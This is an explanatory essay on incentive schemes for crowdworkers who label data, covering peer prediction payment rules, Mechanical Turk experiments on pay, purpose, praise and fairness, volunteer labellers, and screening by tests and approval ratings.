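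When one answer is much more common than the others, workers can also agree by always giving that answer without looking at the items. Suppose a job has two possible answers, A is right on 80% of items, and honest workers are each 90% accurate. Two honest workers will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Two workers who always answer A will agree every time and finish much sooner.

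Even a worker who expects everyone else to be honest may have a reason to lie. If A is much more common than B and workers are only 70% accurate, someone who thinks an item is a B should expect another worker to say B just 45% of the time, so answering A pays better. The requester then loses the rare labels, such as those for the few abusive comments in a large harmless batch, which are often the ones the requester most wants.

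### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fixed the rule by using several items. Say Ann and Ben both label item 1, only Ann labels item 2, and only Ben labels item 3. Ann gains a point if her answer to item 1 matches Ben's, and loses a point if her answer to item 2 matches Ben's answer to item 3. Items 2 and 3 are unrelated, so a match between them reflects only how often the two workers give the same answer regardless of the item.

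In the example above, honest workers answer A on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Two honest workers' answers to different items therefore match 61.5% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). Honest work scores 0.205 (0.82 − 0.615), while always answering A scores 0.

| Behaviour | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Ann's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.820 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
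| Both always answer A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Both answer A at random, 80% of the time | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
| Ann always answers A, Ben is honest | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0 |
| Ann guesses on half her items, Ben is honest | 0.660 | 0.558 | 0.102 |

Halving Ann's attention halves her score, so the rule behaves like the linear pay that Liu and colleagues favour. In general, if Ann's accuracy is p, Ben's is q and a share π of items are As, her average score is

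2(2p − 1)(2q − 1)π(1 − π).

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that everyone working honestly and with full effort is an equilibrium, meaning no worker would gain by changing behaviour alone. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. The requester doesn't need to know how accurate any worker is, and can scale up the payments until they make the effort worthwhile.

The proof assumes that each item has one right answer out of two, that workers who try are right at least half the time, and that they don't know whose answers the requester will compare with theirs. If Ben guesses, q is 0.5 and Ann earns nothing on average, however careful she is. The score also shrinks as one answer becomes more common. If A were right on 99% of items, honest work would score only 0.013, and the requester would have to multiply the payment per point by about 16 to give the same incentive.

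Workers may also agree on something the requester did not ask about. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, a 2016 paper that extends the approach to questions with more than two answers, acknowledges that coordinating in this way may pay better than honesty. In preference comparisons, workers could do so without communicating, through the same shortcuts that defeat consistency checks, such as always picking the longer answer or using the same chatbot. If everyone picks the longer answer, and it appears first in half the pairs, they agree on every shared pair and on half of the unrelated ones, for a score of 0.5. Honest workers who agree on 70% of shared pairs and half of the unrelated ones score 0.2.

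### Two older rules and what they assume

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original peer prediction rule in 2005. It treats each worker's answer as a forecast of another worker's answer. In the running example, a worker who sees an A should expect a second worker to say A with probability 88%, while a worker who sees a B should expect this with probability 35%. The requester converts each answer into the matching forecast and pays for its accuracy, using a scoring rule that pays forecasters the most, on average, when they give their true probabilities. A worker who sees a B but reports an A therefore submits a forecast of 88% while believing 35%, which lowers their expected pay.

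This method works with as few as three people, but the requester has to know how common each answer is and how workers revise their expectations after seeing an item, and the workers must share those expectations. Lehmann thinks these assumptions rarely hold in practice. Even when they do, workers can earn more by all answering A than by answering honestly. With a common scoring rule that pays 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, honest workers in the example average 0.86 and workers who all say A get 0.99.

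Under Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), workers give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If workers predict on average that 20% will choose B and 30% actually do, B scores well even though most people chose A. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who holds view B tends to think the rest of the group underestimates how common B is, and so expects B to score well.

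The requester no longer has to know what workers expect, but the theory still assumes that workers start with the same expectations. According to Lehmann, data from later studies show that people's starting expectations often differ widely. The original rule also needs a large group, because it compares workers' predictions with the actual share of each answer. A large group is expensive for a requester who buys three labels per item. Later versions need only two or three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that in one of them, workers who agree blindly earn the highest possible reward.

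### The Halloween game

The first controlled experiment on how people respond to peer prediction cast doubt on the theory. In 2014, *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reported a game that nearly 2,000 American workers played on Mechanical Turk. Players imagined visiting a house on Halloween. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. In each round, every player in a group of three or four privately received a sweet from the same house, reported which kind it was, and earned an amount that depended on the whole group's reports. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds together, and each player received $1 plus their average earnings per round.

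| Version | Pay if all always give the same answer | Expected pay if all are honest | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's pay best | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | 5% or fewer |
| Three players, both answers pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | Under 4% |
| Four players, one can gain by breaking ranks | $0.80 | $0.90 | None |
| Four players, identical answers pay badly | $0.15 | $0.50 | None |

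In the first version, the share of games in which everyone said "M&M's", whichever sweet they had, rose from 8% to about 46%. When both answers paid the same, players in 36% of games settled on "gummy bears", the slightly more common sweet. The four-player rules stopped most players from settling on a single answer, but didn't make them answer honestly.

Other people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, so they had no financial reason to be honest. Two-thirds of them still told the truth in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players in the three peer prediction versions for which Gao and colleagues give a figure. The flat-pay players also couldn't see anyone else's answers, so the difference in pay may not explain the whole gap.

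Gao and colleagues recognise that the game favoured flat pay. Players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort, whereas a labeller has to study an item before reporting on it truthfully. Players also stayed in the same group for many rounds, so they could learn to coordinate. The instructions told them that any claim was acceptable, which requesters don't tell labellers.

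Another reply is that the particular rules are at fault. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that multiple equilibria may be part of the problem, and looks for rules that make the honest equilibrium stand out. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, always giving the same answer is still an equilibrium, but it earns nothing.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the last version of the Halloween game already paid badly for identical answers and still no group ended up honest. However, honesty wasn't clearly the best policy there either, since players averaged 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents they could have expected if everyone had been honest. The payment table was also hard to reason about, because it paid most for agreeing with exactly two of the other three players.

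### When an honest answer takes work

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes, more closely resembles labelling. People guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the "true" one, and could draw a marble from it as a clue if they first did an unpaid task. One group earned a flat fee, one bet on the right answer, and one bet on other people's answers. The group betting on other people's answers did more unpaid tasks than the flat-fee group but fewer than the group betting on the right answer, and people who did the extra tasks guessed more accurately. Peer-based pay can therefore increase effort when the truth takes work to find. It increased effort less than paying for known answers did, which supports using gold questions wherever they exist.

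Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, asked 891 Mechanical Turk workers in October 2018 to forecast 18 events over a week, such as whether Bitcoin would pass $6,500. Some workers were paid once the outcomes were known. Others were paid daily under a rule derived from Dasgupta and Ghosh's, with the same expected total. The daily payments led people to update their forecasts more often, but the most accurate forecasts generally came from people whose pay depended only on the outcomes, whether or not they also got daily feedback on how they ranked under the peer rule. Lehmann objects that the average forecast in every group was worse than a random guess, so the results may not apply to people who know their subject.

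The Peer Truth Serum pays more for agreeing on a rare answer than on a common one. Lehmann reports small but statistically significant improvements in two field trials of this method, one with students grading each other's work and one with online workers reporting on themselves.

In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain the rule. These experiments therefore tested the effect of that promise, not of the rule itself. Shaw and colleagues did the same in their successful condition. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it reliably makes answers more accurate. In one study, 40% of students voted for a donation when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. When students were promised that honesty would pay, the hypothetical figure fell to 66%.

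A requester could make the same promise, that honesty maximises pay, without using the rule. The promise may also be false, because it holds only if other people are honest and share the expected beliefs. In at least one study, honesty did not maximise pay. Workers who found out would have good reason to distrust the requester's next promise. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend these rules for practical use.

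### A rule for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable before anyone looks at them, but comparisons are linked. If people prefer answer X to Y and Y to Z, they will probably prefer X to Z. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, used this link to design a payment rule that requires each worker to judge only one pair.

When a worker says that X is better than Y, the requester looks up what two other workers said about a third answer, Z. The first worker earns a bonus if one of them preferred Z to Y, and pays a penalty if the other preferred Z to X. Someone who honestly prefers X to Y has reason to think that X is good and Y is poor, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X.

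If X, Z and Y have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and −1, other workers prefer Z to Y 73% of the time and Z to X 27% of the time. If the bonus adds two points and the penalty subtracts two, a worker who chooses X earns 0.92 points on average. Choosing Y swaps the conditions for the bonus and penalty, so the worker loses 0.92 points on average. If everyone else answers at random, the bonus and penalty cancel on average.

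Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium. They also prove that no equilibrium in which all workers follow the same strategy pays more, though one in which everyone reports the opposite of their opinion pays the same. Their proof ignores the effort of reading the answers. The rule also requires at least three answers to each prompt, with overlapping comparisons, and a requester who starts from an arbitrary list of pairs may need up to six times as many comparisons. The rule doesn't stop workers from all choosing the longer answer, because length, unlike honest judgment, ranks answers with perfect consistency.

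Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women of similar age and background. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive payment for their real answers, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The women never saw the payment rule, so the test doesn't show whether it would make people answer more honestly.

### Combining peer scores with a bonus

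Nearly all these rules guarantee only that honesty gives the highest average score. That is enough if pay rises linearly with the score and workers care only about average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that it may not be enough if the requester pays a bonus for reaching a pass mark.

In one version of the agreement-minus-agreement rule, a worker answers two questions, and each serves once as the shared item and once as the penalty item. A worker who gives the same answer to both always scores zero. An honest worker averages more than zero but sometimes scores below it. If the requester pays a bonus to everyone who scores at least zero, a worker can be sure of getting it by giving the same answer twice without reading the questions.

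Zhang and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, which they call stochastically dominant truthfulness. If the other workers are honest, an honest worker should be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given pass mark. Anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who dislike risk, then has no reason to be dishonest.

A lottery can provide this guarantee. The requester converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score 60% of the way from the minimum to the maximum gives a 60% chance. The worker's chance of winning then depends only on their average score, which honesty maximises. But a single draw discards most of the information in a long job. For plain agreement on 100 questions, it makes payment ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to the noise. Splitting the questions into groups and holding a draw for each recovers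 some of that information.

Zhang and colleagues' rule, enforced agreement, fixes how many times each answer may count. If the quota is 74 As and 26 Bs and a worker submits 80 As, the program changes six randomly chosen As to Bs before counting matches with another worker. Answering A too often therefore no longer helps. The guarantee holds for questions with two possible answers, provided that seeing an A makes a worker more likely to expect an A from someone else. It can fail with three or more.

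In simulations based on real labels, Zhang and colleagues found that enforced agreement with a bonus for roughly the top quarter of scores achieved a given level of effort for less money than any of the linear schemes tested. In Liu and colleagues' theory, however, linear pay does better as the number of checks grows. The difference could arise because Liu and colleagues assume that workers dislike risk, while the simulated workers cared only about average pay and the requester could never charge them for a bad score. Zhang and colleagues did not test their scheme on people.

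### Does the rule punish a sincere minority?

The rules treat a worker who is in the minority on one item differently from a worker whose tastes are unusual in general. In the running example, a worker who sees a rare B can still expect an honest peer to say B 65% of the time, because the worker's own observation is evidence of what others will see. Reporting B therefore pays.

That reasoning fails for workers who know their tastes are unusual. Suppose 70% of workers prefer formal answers, 30% prefer casual ones, and each kind of answer appears first in half the pairs. A worker who prefers casual answers and says so agrees with a random peer on 30% of shared pairs and 50% of unrelated ones, for a score of −0.2 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Pretending to prefer formal answers scores +0.2. The requester would be paying that worker to lie, and a reward model trained on the results would predict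 that almost everybody prefers formal answers.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their rule. In their example, an early adopter of new phones may gain by misreporting when scored against two people who care mainly about price and ease of use. They think their assumption that workers are alike is reasonable for judging the quality of language-model answers, but not for polarised subjects such as politics. Preference data contain both sorts of question, since workers may agree about which answer has the better arithmetic but disagree about which joke is in poor taste.

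Unpopular views fare better under the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards an answer for being more common than predicted rather than for being common. But a minority gets no such reward if everyone predicts its size correctly, and it loses by answering honestly if others overestimate its size.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to score and train language models instead of paying people. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, they call the assumption of shared beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use. They prove that honesty can be approximately the best policy even when beliefs differ, if the pool is large and varied and everyone's beliefs come from the same overall distribution. A requester with three workers per pair is far from having such a pool.

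Comparing workers with like-minded peers might help. Chen and colleagues propose a second rule that pays people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. They tried it on data showing which of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm listened to Lady Gaga. More than 76% of the users would have earned a positive payment by answering truthfully. A vendor could similarly group workers by taste, but workers who know each other can agree on their answers beforehand.

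## Meaning, purpose and fairness as motives

Bonuses and peer scores give workers a financial reason to take care. Workers may also have intrinsic motivation, which is the willingness to do a task well for its interest or purpose, apart from pay. Requesters can try to encourage this by explaining what the labels are for, thanking or praising workers, or making the work more enjoyable. Workers may also try harder for a requester they think treats them fairly, though their sense of fairness depends partly on pay. On Mechanical Turk, a worthwhile purpose led people to do more work, but the evidence that it made their labels more accurate is mixed.

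### Marking tumour cells

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers (1,318 from the United States and 1,153 from India) to mark cells in medical images. The job looked like ordinary work, and the workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Once workers accepted the job, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

One group watched a video in which the researchers thanked them and explained that they had more images of tumour cells than they could label themselves. The second group's video gave the same instructions but left out the thanks and the explanation, and called the cells "objects of interest". The third group watched the same video as the second, but also learned that the researchers would not record their labels.

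Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned ten cents for the first image, nine for the second and so on down to two cents, and could stop after any image. They first had to watch three minutes of unpaid video and pass a quiz, and about a quarter of them left without labelling anything.

| Result | Told the purpose | Told nothing | Told labels would be discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
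| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Average number of images, among those who labelled any | 7.1 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, averaged over workers | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

Telling workers the purpose raised the share who labelled at least one image by 4.6 percentage points. Warning them that their labels would be discarded lowered it by about four points, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. All these workers had already accepted the job, so the figures measure the effect on whether people stayed, not on whether they would respond to an advertisement that mentioned cancer research.

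The purpose had a larger effect on quantity, raising the share of workers who labelled five or more images by 8.5 points, or almost a quarter. The warning had no reliable effect on quantity.

Chandler and Kapelner compared quality by counting every image equally. Workers who knew the purpose were 0.7 points more precise than those told nothing, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers who expected the researchers to discard their labels were 7.2 points less precise. This is nearly twice the gap between the averages in the table, which count each worker equally, so people who labelled many images probably account for much of the loss.

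The effects by country, in percentage points compared with workers told nothing, were as follows.

| Result | Purpose, US | Purpose, India | Discarded, US | Discarded, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | +5.1 | Unclear | −2.3 | −6.8 |
| Labelled five or more images | +8.9 | +7.0 | −5.0 | −1.6 |
| Cells marked precisely | +3.9 | −3.1 | −6.1 | −8.7 |

Chandler and Kapelner list a fall of 2.3 points among Indian workers, but this is probably a mistake. They also report that the effect was the same in both countries, and a gain of 4.6 points overall and 5.1 among Americans implies a gain of about four points among Indians. They had expected Indian workers to care less about meaning, because more of them relied on Mechanical Turk for their main income. But they found no reliable difference between the countries in how knowing the purpose affected whether workers joined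 or how much they did, or in how much the warning harmed precision. Knowing the purpose may have made Americans slightly more precise, but that result was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and the number of images.

### Why discarded labels were worse

Workers told that their labels will be discarded may be careless because the work seems pointless or because no one can reject it. Chandler and Kapelner mention the second explanation, and their survey after the task gives it some support. On a five-point scale, workers who expected their labels to be discarded rated the task's meaningfulness at 3.4 on average, compared with 3.5 for those told nothing and 4.4 for those told the purpose. The warning therefore made labels worse without making the task seem much less meaningful, at least to the workers who stayed long enough to answer.

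Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues later paid Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe fragments of Latin (*Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, 2019). They told 400 of the workers that typing errors would not affect their bonuses and that their work would be approved automatically. These workers made no more errors than those who weren't told this. So removing the check doesn't always make people careless, and Chandler and Kapelner's workers may have been responding to the waste. But typing a line correctly is easier than clicking within two pixels of the centre of 90 cells, so the transcribers may have had less to gain from being careless.

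The tumour cell experiment also can't separate the effect of purpose from that of recognition, because the same group received both the explanation and the thanks. It didn't test enjoyment separately either. American workers who knew the purpose rated the task 1.3 points more meaningful than those told nothing, but only 0.3 points more enjoyable.

### Helping a charity or a company

In *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* (2011), Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues varied both pay and purpose in one Mechanical Turk experiment. They told workers that they were helping either a charitable organisation or a business, and offered several rates of pay. Higher pay got more work done but did not improve its quality, much as Mason and Watts had found, while the charitable purpose improved quality.

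Rogstadius and colleagues compared a charity with a business, while Chandler and Kapelner compared a medical purpose with no stated purpose, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Workers who aren't told a purpose can imagine one. One worker who was told nothing about the tumour images guessed that the objects were cells and found this fairly interesting, and another suggested using workers for similar jobs in pathology. Such guesses would have made the groups more alike and hidden part of the benefit of stating a purpose.

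*What Motivates Effort?* compared purpose with pay as motives among 9,861 Mechanical Turk workers, who all received a dollar for pressing two keys in turn for ten minutes. People worked harder when their score earned money for the Red Cross, but no harder when the donation was ten cents per 100 points than when it was one cent. They apparently liked helping a charity but cared little about the amount.

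Other workers in the same experiment earned nothing extra for themselves or a charity, but some read that the researchers were interested in how fast people pressed keys and wanted them to do their best. This message and two others that compared workers with their peers raised output by 15% to 21%. A piece rate of one cent per 1,000 points, which added only a cent or two to most people's pay, raised output by 24%. The task measured only speed, so it can't show whether either kind of encouragement would make labels more accurate.

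### Praise and goals

Encouragement can also reduce output. In their main experiment, Fest and colleagues invited 2,700 experienced American workers to transcribe Latin for ten minutes for $2. Before starting, some saw a message in which the researchers said how happy they were to have them and praised them as successful, diligent workers with an impressive approval rating. The researchers called this "positive expectations", though the message contained thanks and praise but no request.

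Workers who read a message of praise completed 1.2 fewer fragments than those who saw no message, about 5% less than an average of 23.7. They had more time for each fragment but didn't make fewer mistakes. Fest and colleagues suggest that praise from a stranger who has hired someone for ten minutes may seem insincere or even provocative, but they did not test this explanation.

A different group read that efficient work was important and that they should try to submit at least 25 fragments. This goal had no significant effect on average output or errors, but it made output vary less between workers. It also seems to have cancelled the benefit of paying by the fragment. Workers without a goal did more when they earned an extra one or five cents per fragment, but the extra pay made little difference to workers with one. People may take a target as a sign of how much work is enough, as workers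 seem to have done with Ho and colleagues' target of five spelling mistakes.

Both the successful message about tumour cells and the unsuccessful one about Latin included thanks, so thanking workers doesn't reliably help or harm. The tumour message also gave them a reason to care about the work, whereas the Latin message only expressed the requester's good opinion of them.

### Does fair pay lead to better work?

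Mason and Watts suspected that higher pay failed to improve accuracy because workers at every rate felt underpaid. If so, a raise should help when it makes pay seem fair. *When Does More Money Work?* (Ye, You and Robert, 2017) tested this idea on 152 American Mechanical Turk workers, offering 40 cents to some and a dollar to others for the same job. Workers had two minutes to click a green button as many times as they could while it kept changing position. They also took a test of whether they read instructions, in which the last of three screens told them to click the title instead of answering the question. Afterwards they rated how fair their pay was.

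Workers paid a dollar rated their pay as fairer than lower-paid workers did, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 2.9. Higher pay did not directly improve performance on either task. In the clicking task, each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 5.6 more clicks. Ye and colleagues therefore conclude that higher pay increased clicking indirectly, by making workers feel fairly treated. They found no such effect on reading the instructions.

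Pay had only a small indirect effect through perceived fairness. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds, paying a dollar instead of 40 cents raised perceived fairness by 0.75 points, which corresponds to about four more clicks on an average of 147. Among workers who thought their pay equally fair, those paid a dollar made about eight fewer clicks than those paid 40 cents. Combining the two differences, the better-paid group made slightly fewer clicks, so a requester would have gained nothing by raising the pay.

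Doing good work may also have led workers to see the pay as fair, rather than the other way around. Ye and colleagues asked about fairness after the tasks, and one of their three questions was whether the payment was justified given the worker's performance. Someone who had clicked through the tasks quickly had good reason to agree. The researchers also posted the two pay rates at different times, and workers saw the rate before accepting, so the groups may have differed from the start.

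A better test would keep pay constant and change only how fair it seems, perhaps by telling a random half of workers how the requester calculated their pay. Generosity alone doesn't seem to affect output much. In *What Motivates Effort?*, an unexpected gift of 40 cents had only a small effect, smaller than academic experts had predicted.

### When a small payment is worse than none

Paying people may weaken the other reasons they have for doing a task, an effect called crowding out. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci let students play with a puzzle, paid some of them to solve it in a second session, and stopped paying them in a third. In the third session, the students who had been paid spent less time on the puzzle than those who had not.

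Deci's experiment was about what happens after payment ends. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, reported that a small payment could reduce performance while people were still receiving it. They gave 160 Israeli students 60 shekels each to take a 50-question reasoning test, and some could also earn money for each correct answer. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected money for charity door to door, and some could keep a percentage as pay.

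| Extra pay for each correct answer | Average correct | Share of donations paid to collectors | Average collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | None | 239 shekels |
| 0.1 shekel | 23.1 | 1% | 154 shekels |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 10% | 219 shekels |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | | |

People acting as employers didn't expect a small payment to make answers worse on average, as it did. Of 53 students who would earn a shekel for each correct answer by someone else, 46 chose to offer that person a tenth of it as an incentive. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that offering money changes how people see the activity. A teenager who sees collecting for charity as a good deed might see it as a badly paid job if offered a 1% commission. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) tested this explanation against the idea that a payment reveals something about the task or the worker, and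 found that the change in how people see the activity fitted their results better.

The evidence for the drop is weaker than the paper's fame suggests. In the 1998 working paper, neither the fall in test scores nor the fall in donations was significant at the usual 5% level (p was about 0.09 and 0.10). Much of each fall came from people who hardly tried. Eleven of the 40 students offered a tenth of a shekel got fewer than 16 answers right, compared with six of the 40 offered nothing. Without these students, the gap between the two groups shrank from 5.3 answers to 2.4 and could easily have been due to chance. But among the ten most successful pairs of collectors in each group, those on a 1% commission raised reliably less than those who were unpaid, so people giving up can't explain the whole drop.

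Individual differences also make small groups hard to compare. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis of the test scores in which the best and worst students paid the same high rate differed by 34 correct answers. The largest difference between the median students at any two pay levels was 13.

The broader evidence that pay crowds out intrinsic motivation is also disputed. *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* reviews more than 100 tests of this claim and argues that typical experiments left out measures of performance that might have contradicted it. It adds that people whose pay stops without warning may work less because they are disappointed, not because they have lost interest. The paper also reports a new field experiment designed to address these problems, in which standard economic theory best fitted the results on output, productivity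 and quitting.

On Mechanical Turk, small payments have mostly helped. Many of the experts surveyed for *What Motivates Effort?* expected a payment of one cent per 1,000 points to cause some crowding out, and their average forecast was about 12% below the effort people actually made. When DellaVigna and Pope repeated the key-pressing experiment three years later, the pay schemes and messages ranked in nearly the same order. In the Latin experiment, an extra cent per fragment raised output by about 6%, as much as five cents did, without increasing errors.

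Crowding out may happen even where everyone is already paid. Gneezy and Rustichini's students had received a flat payment before the extra money seemed to put some of them off. Those students and the teenagers had another reason to try, such as wanting to do well on a test or to help a charity, which the key-pressers probably lacked. Most people on Mechanical Turk came at least partly for money, so a small bonus was unlikely to change how they saw the work. But Kaufmann, Schulze and Veit (2011), in *More than fun and money*, surveyed 431 of them and found that intrinsic motives mattered more than outside rewards to many, so some risk remains. Rogstadius and colleagues found no crowding out on the platform, and report that pay and a good purpose reinforced each other.

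### Volunteers looking for planets

If pay weakened people's interest enough to harm the quality of their work, unpaid enthusiasts should clearly outperform paid workers. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared the two groups on a task from Planet Hunters, a website where volunteers help astronomers search for distant planets. Participants looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked brief dips, which can mean a planet is passing in front of the star. The researchers knew where some of the dips were because astronomers had added simulated ones to real data.

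The researchers hired 356 Mechanical Turk workers and randomly assigned them to one of three payment schemes, none of which depended on accuracy. Workers earned about two cents for each dip they marked, 3.3 cents for each graph, or eight cents a minute. The researchers chose these rates to make hourly earnings similar, and earnings came to between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour. Precision is the share of a person's marks that were real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the person marked.

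| Group | Precision | Recall | Seconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 65.6% | 51.8% | 50 |
| Paid per mark | 63.5% | 48.5% | 28 |
| Paid per graph | 66.0% | 45.4% | 21 |
| Paid per minute | 71.3% | 49.7% | 35 |

Volunteers found slightly more of the dips in the graphs than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false marks. The volunteers' accuracy fell less as the dips became harder to see. On the hardest graphs, their marks were more precise than those of workers paid per mark or per graph, but on the easiest graphs they were less precise than those of workers paid per graph or per minute.

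These differences may have little to do with motivation. Planet Hunters attracted dedicated amateur astronomers as well as people who visited once, while the paid workers had only a short tutorial. The volunteers also used a different interface that sometimes asked extra questions, which may have made them look slower than they were.

Comparisons among the three paid groups are fairer because workers were randomly assigned to them. Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph, and did better work, which supports the argument that paying per item encourages workers to rush. Their work also cost more, at about 4.6 cents per graph instead of 3.3. Workers paid per mark found more real dips but also marked more that weren't there, averaging 1.9 marks per graph compared with about 1.4 in the other paid groups.

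These workers cared about more than pay. Many said they stopped because they weren't sure they were doing the job well. Some feared that their work would be rejected, but others seem to have cared about giving the requester good data. Very few said they stopped because they had reached a target for time or money.

### Unpaid preference data

Volunteers also compare chatbot answers. In OpenAssistant, an open-source project, thousands of volunteers wrote prompts and replies and ranked the replies. The organisers released the data in 2023. On Chatbot Arena, which began the same year, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By 2026, OpenAssistant had long since stopped collecting data, and Chatbot Arena had grown from an academic project into a company.

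The two projects appeal to different motives. Someone who ranks replies for an open-source project may want a good free model to exist, and careless rankings would make that less likely. A visitor to a voting site may only want a free answer, or may be curious which models wrote the two replies. Chatbot Arena reveals the names after the vote, which gives visitors a reason to vote but not to read both replies carefully. A visitor who supports a particular company may try to recognise its model and vote for it regardless of the quality of its reply.

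Neither kind of volunteer loses money by slowing down, so neither has the pressure to rush that comes with pay per item. But a project can't withhold pay from volunteers for careless work, and it can't easily check the consistency of a visitor who votes only once.

Selection effects matter more for preference data than on Planet Hunters, where a dip in the graph is either real or not, whoever looks at it. Preference data reflect the tastes of whoever takes part, so if most volunteers are programmers, the reward model will learn what programmers like. Volunteers on a voting site also write the prompts, so their interests affect which questions the data cover as well as which answers win.

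Offering a small payment might attract other kinds of people, but it could also discourage some of these volunteers, as the 1% commission may have discouraged the teenagers collecting for charity.

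## Screening and training workers

Requesters can improve labels by screening out less accurate workers or by training them to do better. Suppose half the people who accept a job label 90% of items correctly and the other half 70%, for an average of 80%. Removing the weaker half with a test raises the average to 90%, and so does training them to match the rest. Screening leaves the requester with half as many workers, while training takes time that someone has to pay for. Requesters often teach workers the rules and then drop those who fail a test on them, so if the labels improve, they can't tell how much of the gain came from the teaching.

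### Screening, training and bonuses on the same tasks

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert compared screening, training and bonuses on Mechanical Turk in 2015, in a study Adam summarises for a university seminar in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*. Workers estimated how many people were in a picture, rated how positive or negative tweets were, or picked the odd word out of five. Some had to pass a reading comprehension test before they could start. Others studied examples of labelled items and then had to label some practice items correctly. Some were offered a bonus that doubled their pay for giving the same answer as the majority.

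On the pictures and tweets, nearly every version with screening or training produced reliably better labels than the bonus alone or an ordinary filter, which admitted workers with a 95% approval rating and 100 completed tasks. Combining screening, training and the bonus gave the best results. But the bonus made no reliable difference to workers who had passed the screening or training, and workers offered only the bonus did slightly worse than those offered no bonus. That drop may be due to chance, or workers may have tried to guess what others would say, which the bonus rewarded.

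The training also screened workers, since anyone who couldn't label the practice items correctly never began the job. Some of its benefit therefore probably came from excluding people who would have labeled poorly.

Mitra and colleagues also had workers rate how credible tweets about world events were. They compared screening and training workers in advance with having workers improve on earlier answers. Screening and training did slightly better, though not reliably. Adam points out that this approach is also easier to scale, because a requester screens or trains each person once but has to repeat the improvement process for every item.

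### Approval ratings

Filtering workers by approval rating did worse than no filter on all three tasks in Mitra and colleagues' main comparison. An approval rating is a crude guide to skill because it covers every kind of task a worker has done and depends on how readily requesters reject work. Someone who has filled in a thousand surveys may have a perfect rating but no experience of judging summaries.

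A stricter filter on approval ratings can help. For *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld divided American Mechanical Turk workers into 15 groups by approval rating and number of approved tasks. About 15 people from each group marked every mention of two particular things in a short document, and about 15 rated the sentiment of ten texts. Workers with ratings below 99% did consistently poorly on both tasks. In the marking task, fewer than a quarter of them met Kummerfeld's standard for a good effort.

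Experience had a less consistent effect. Among workers with ratings of at least 99%, those with more approved tasks did better at marking mentions, but in the sentiment task the least and most experienced did better than those in between. With 15 people in a group, two or three workers can produce this pattern by chance. Many people also opened the marking task and left without finishing, especially in the groups that did best, so experienced workers may have scored well partly because those who found the task hard quit.

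Kummerfeld concludes that requesters could lower the common minimum of 5,000 approved tasks to 2,500 without losing much quality. The higher minimum is hard on newcomers. Workers on Reddit reported taking a median of 2.25 months to reach 5,000 tasks, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. Most of that work was badly paid, because better-paying requesters tended to demand experience.

Workers can quickly earn an approval rating high enough to meet a strict requirement, but they can also lose it through no fault of their own. If a requester unfairly rejects 20 of a worker's first 1,000 tasks, the worker's rating falls to 98%. The worker then needs another 1,000 approvals in a row to get back to 99%.

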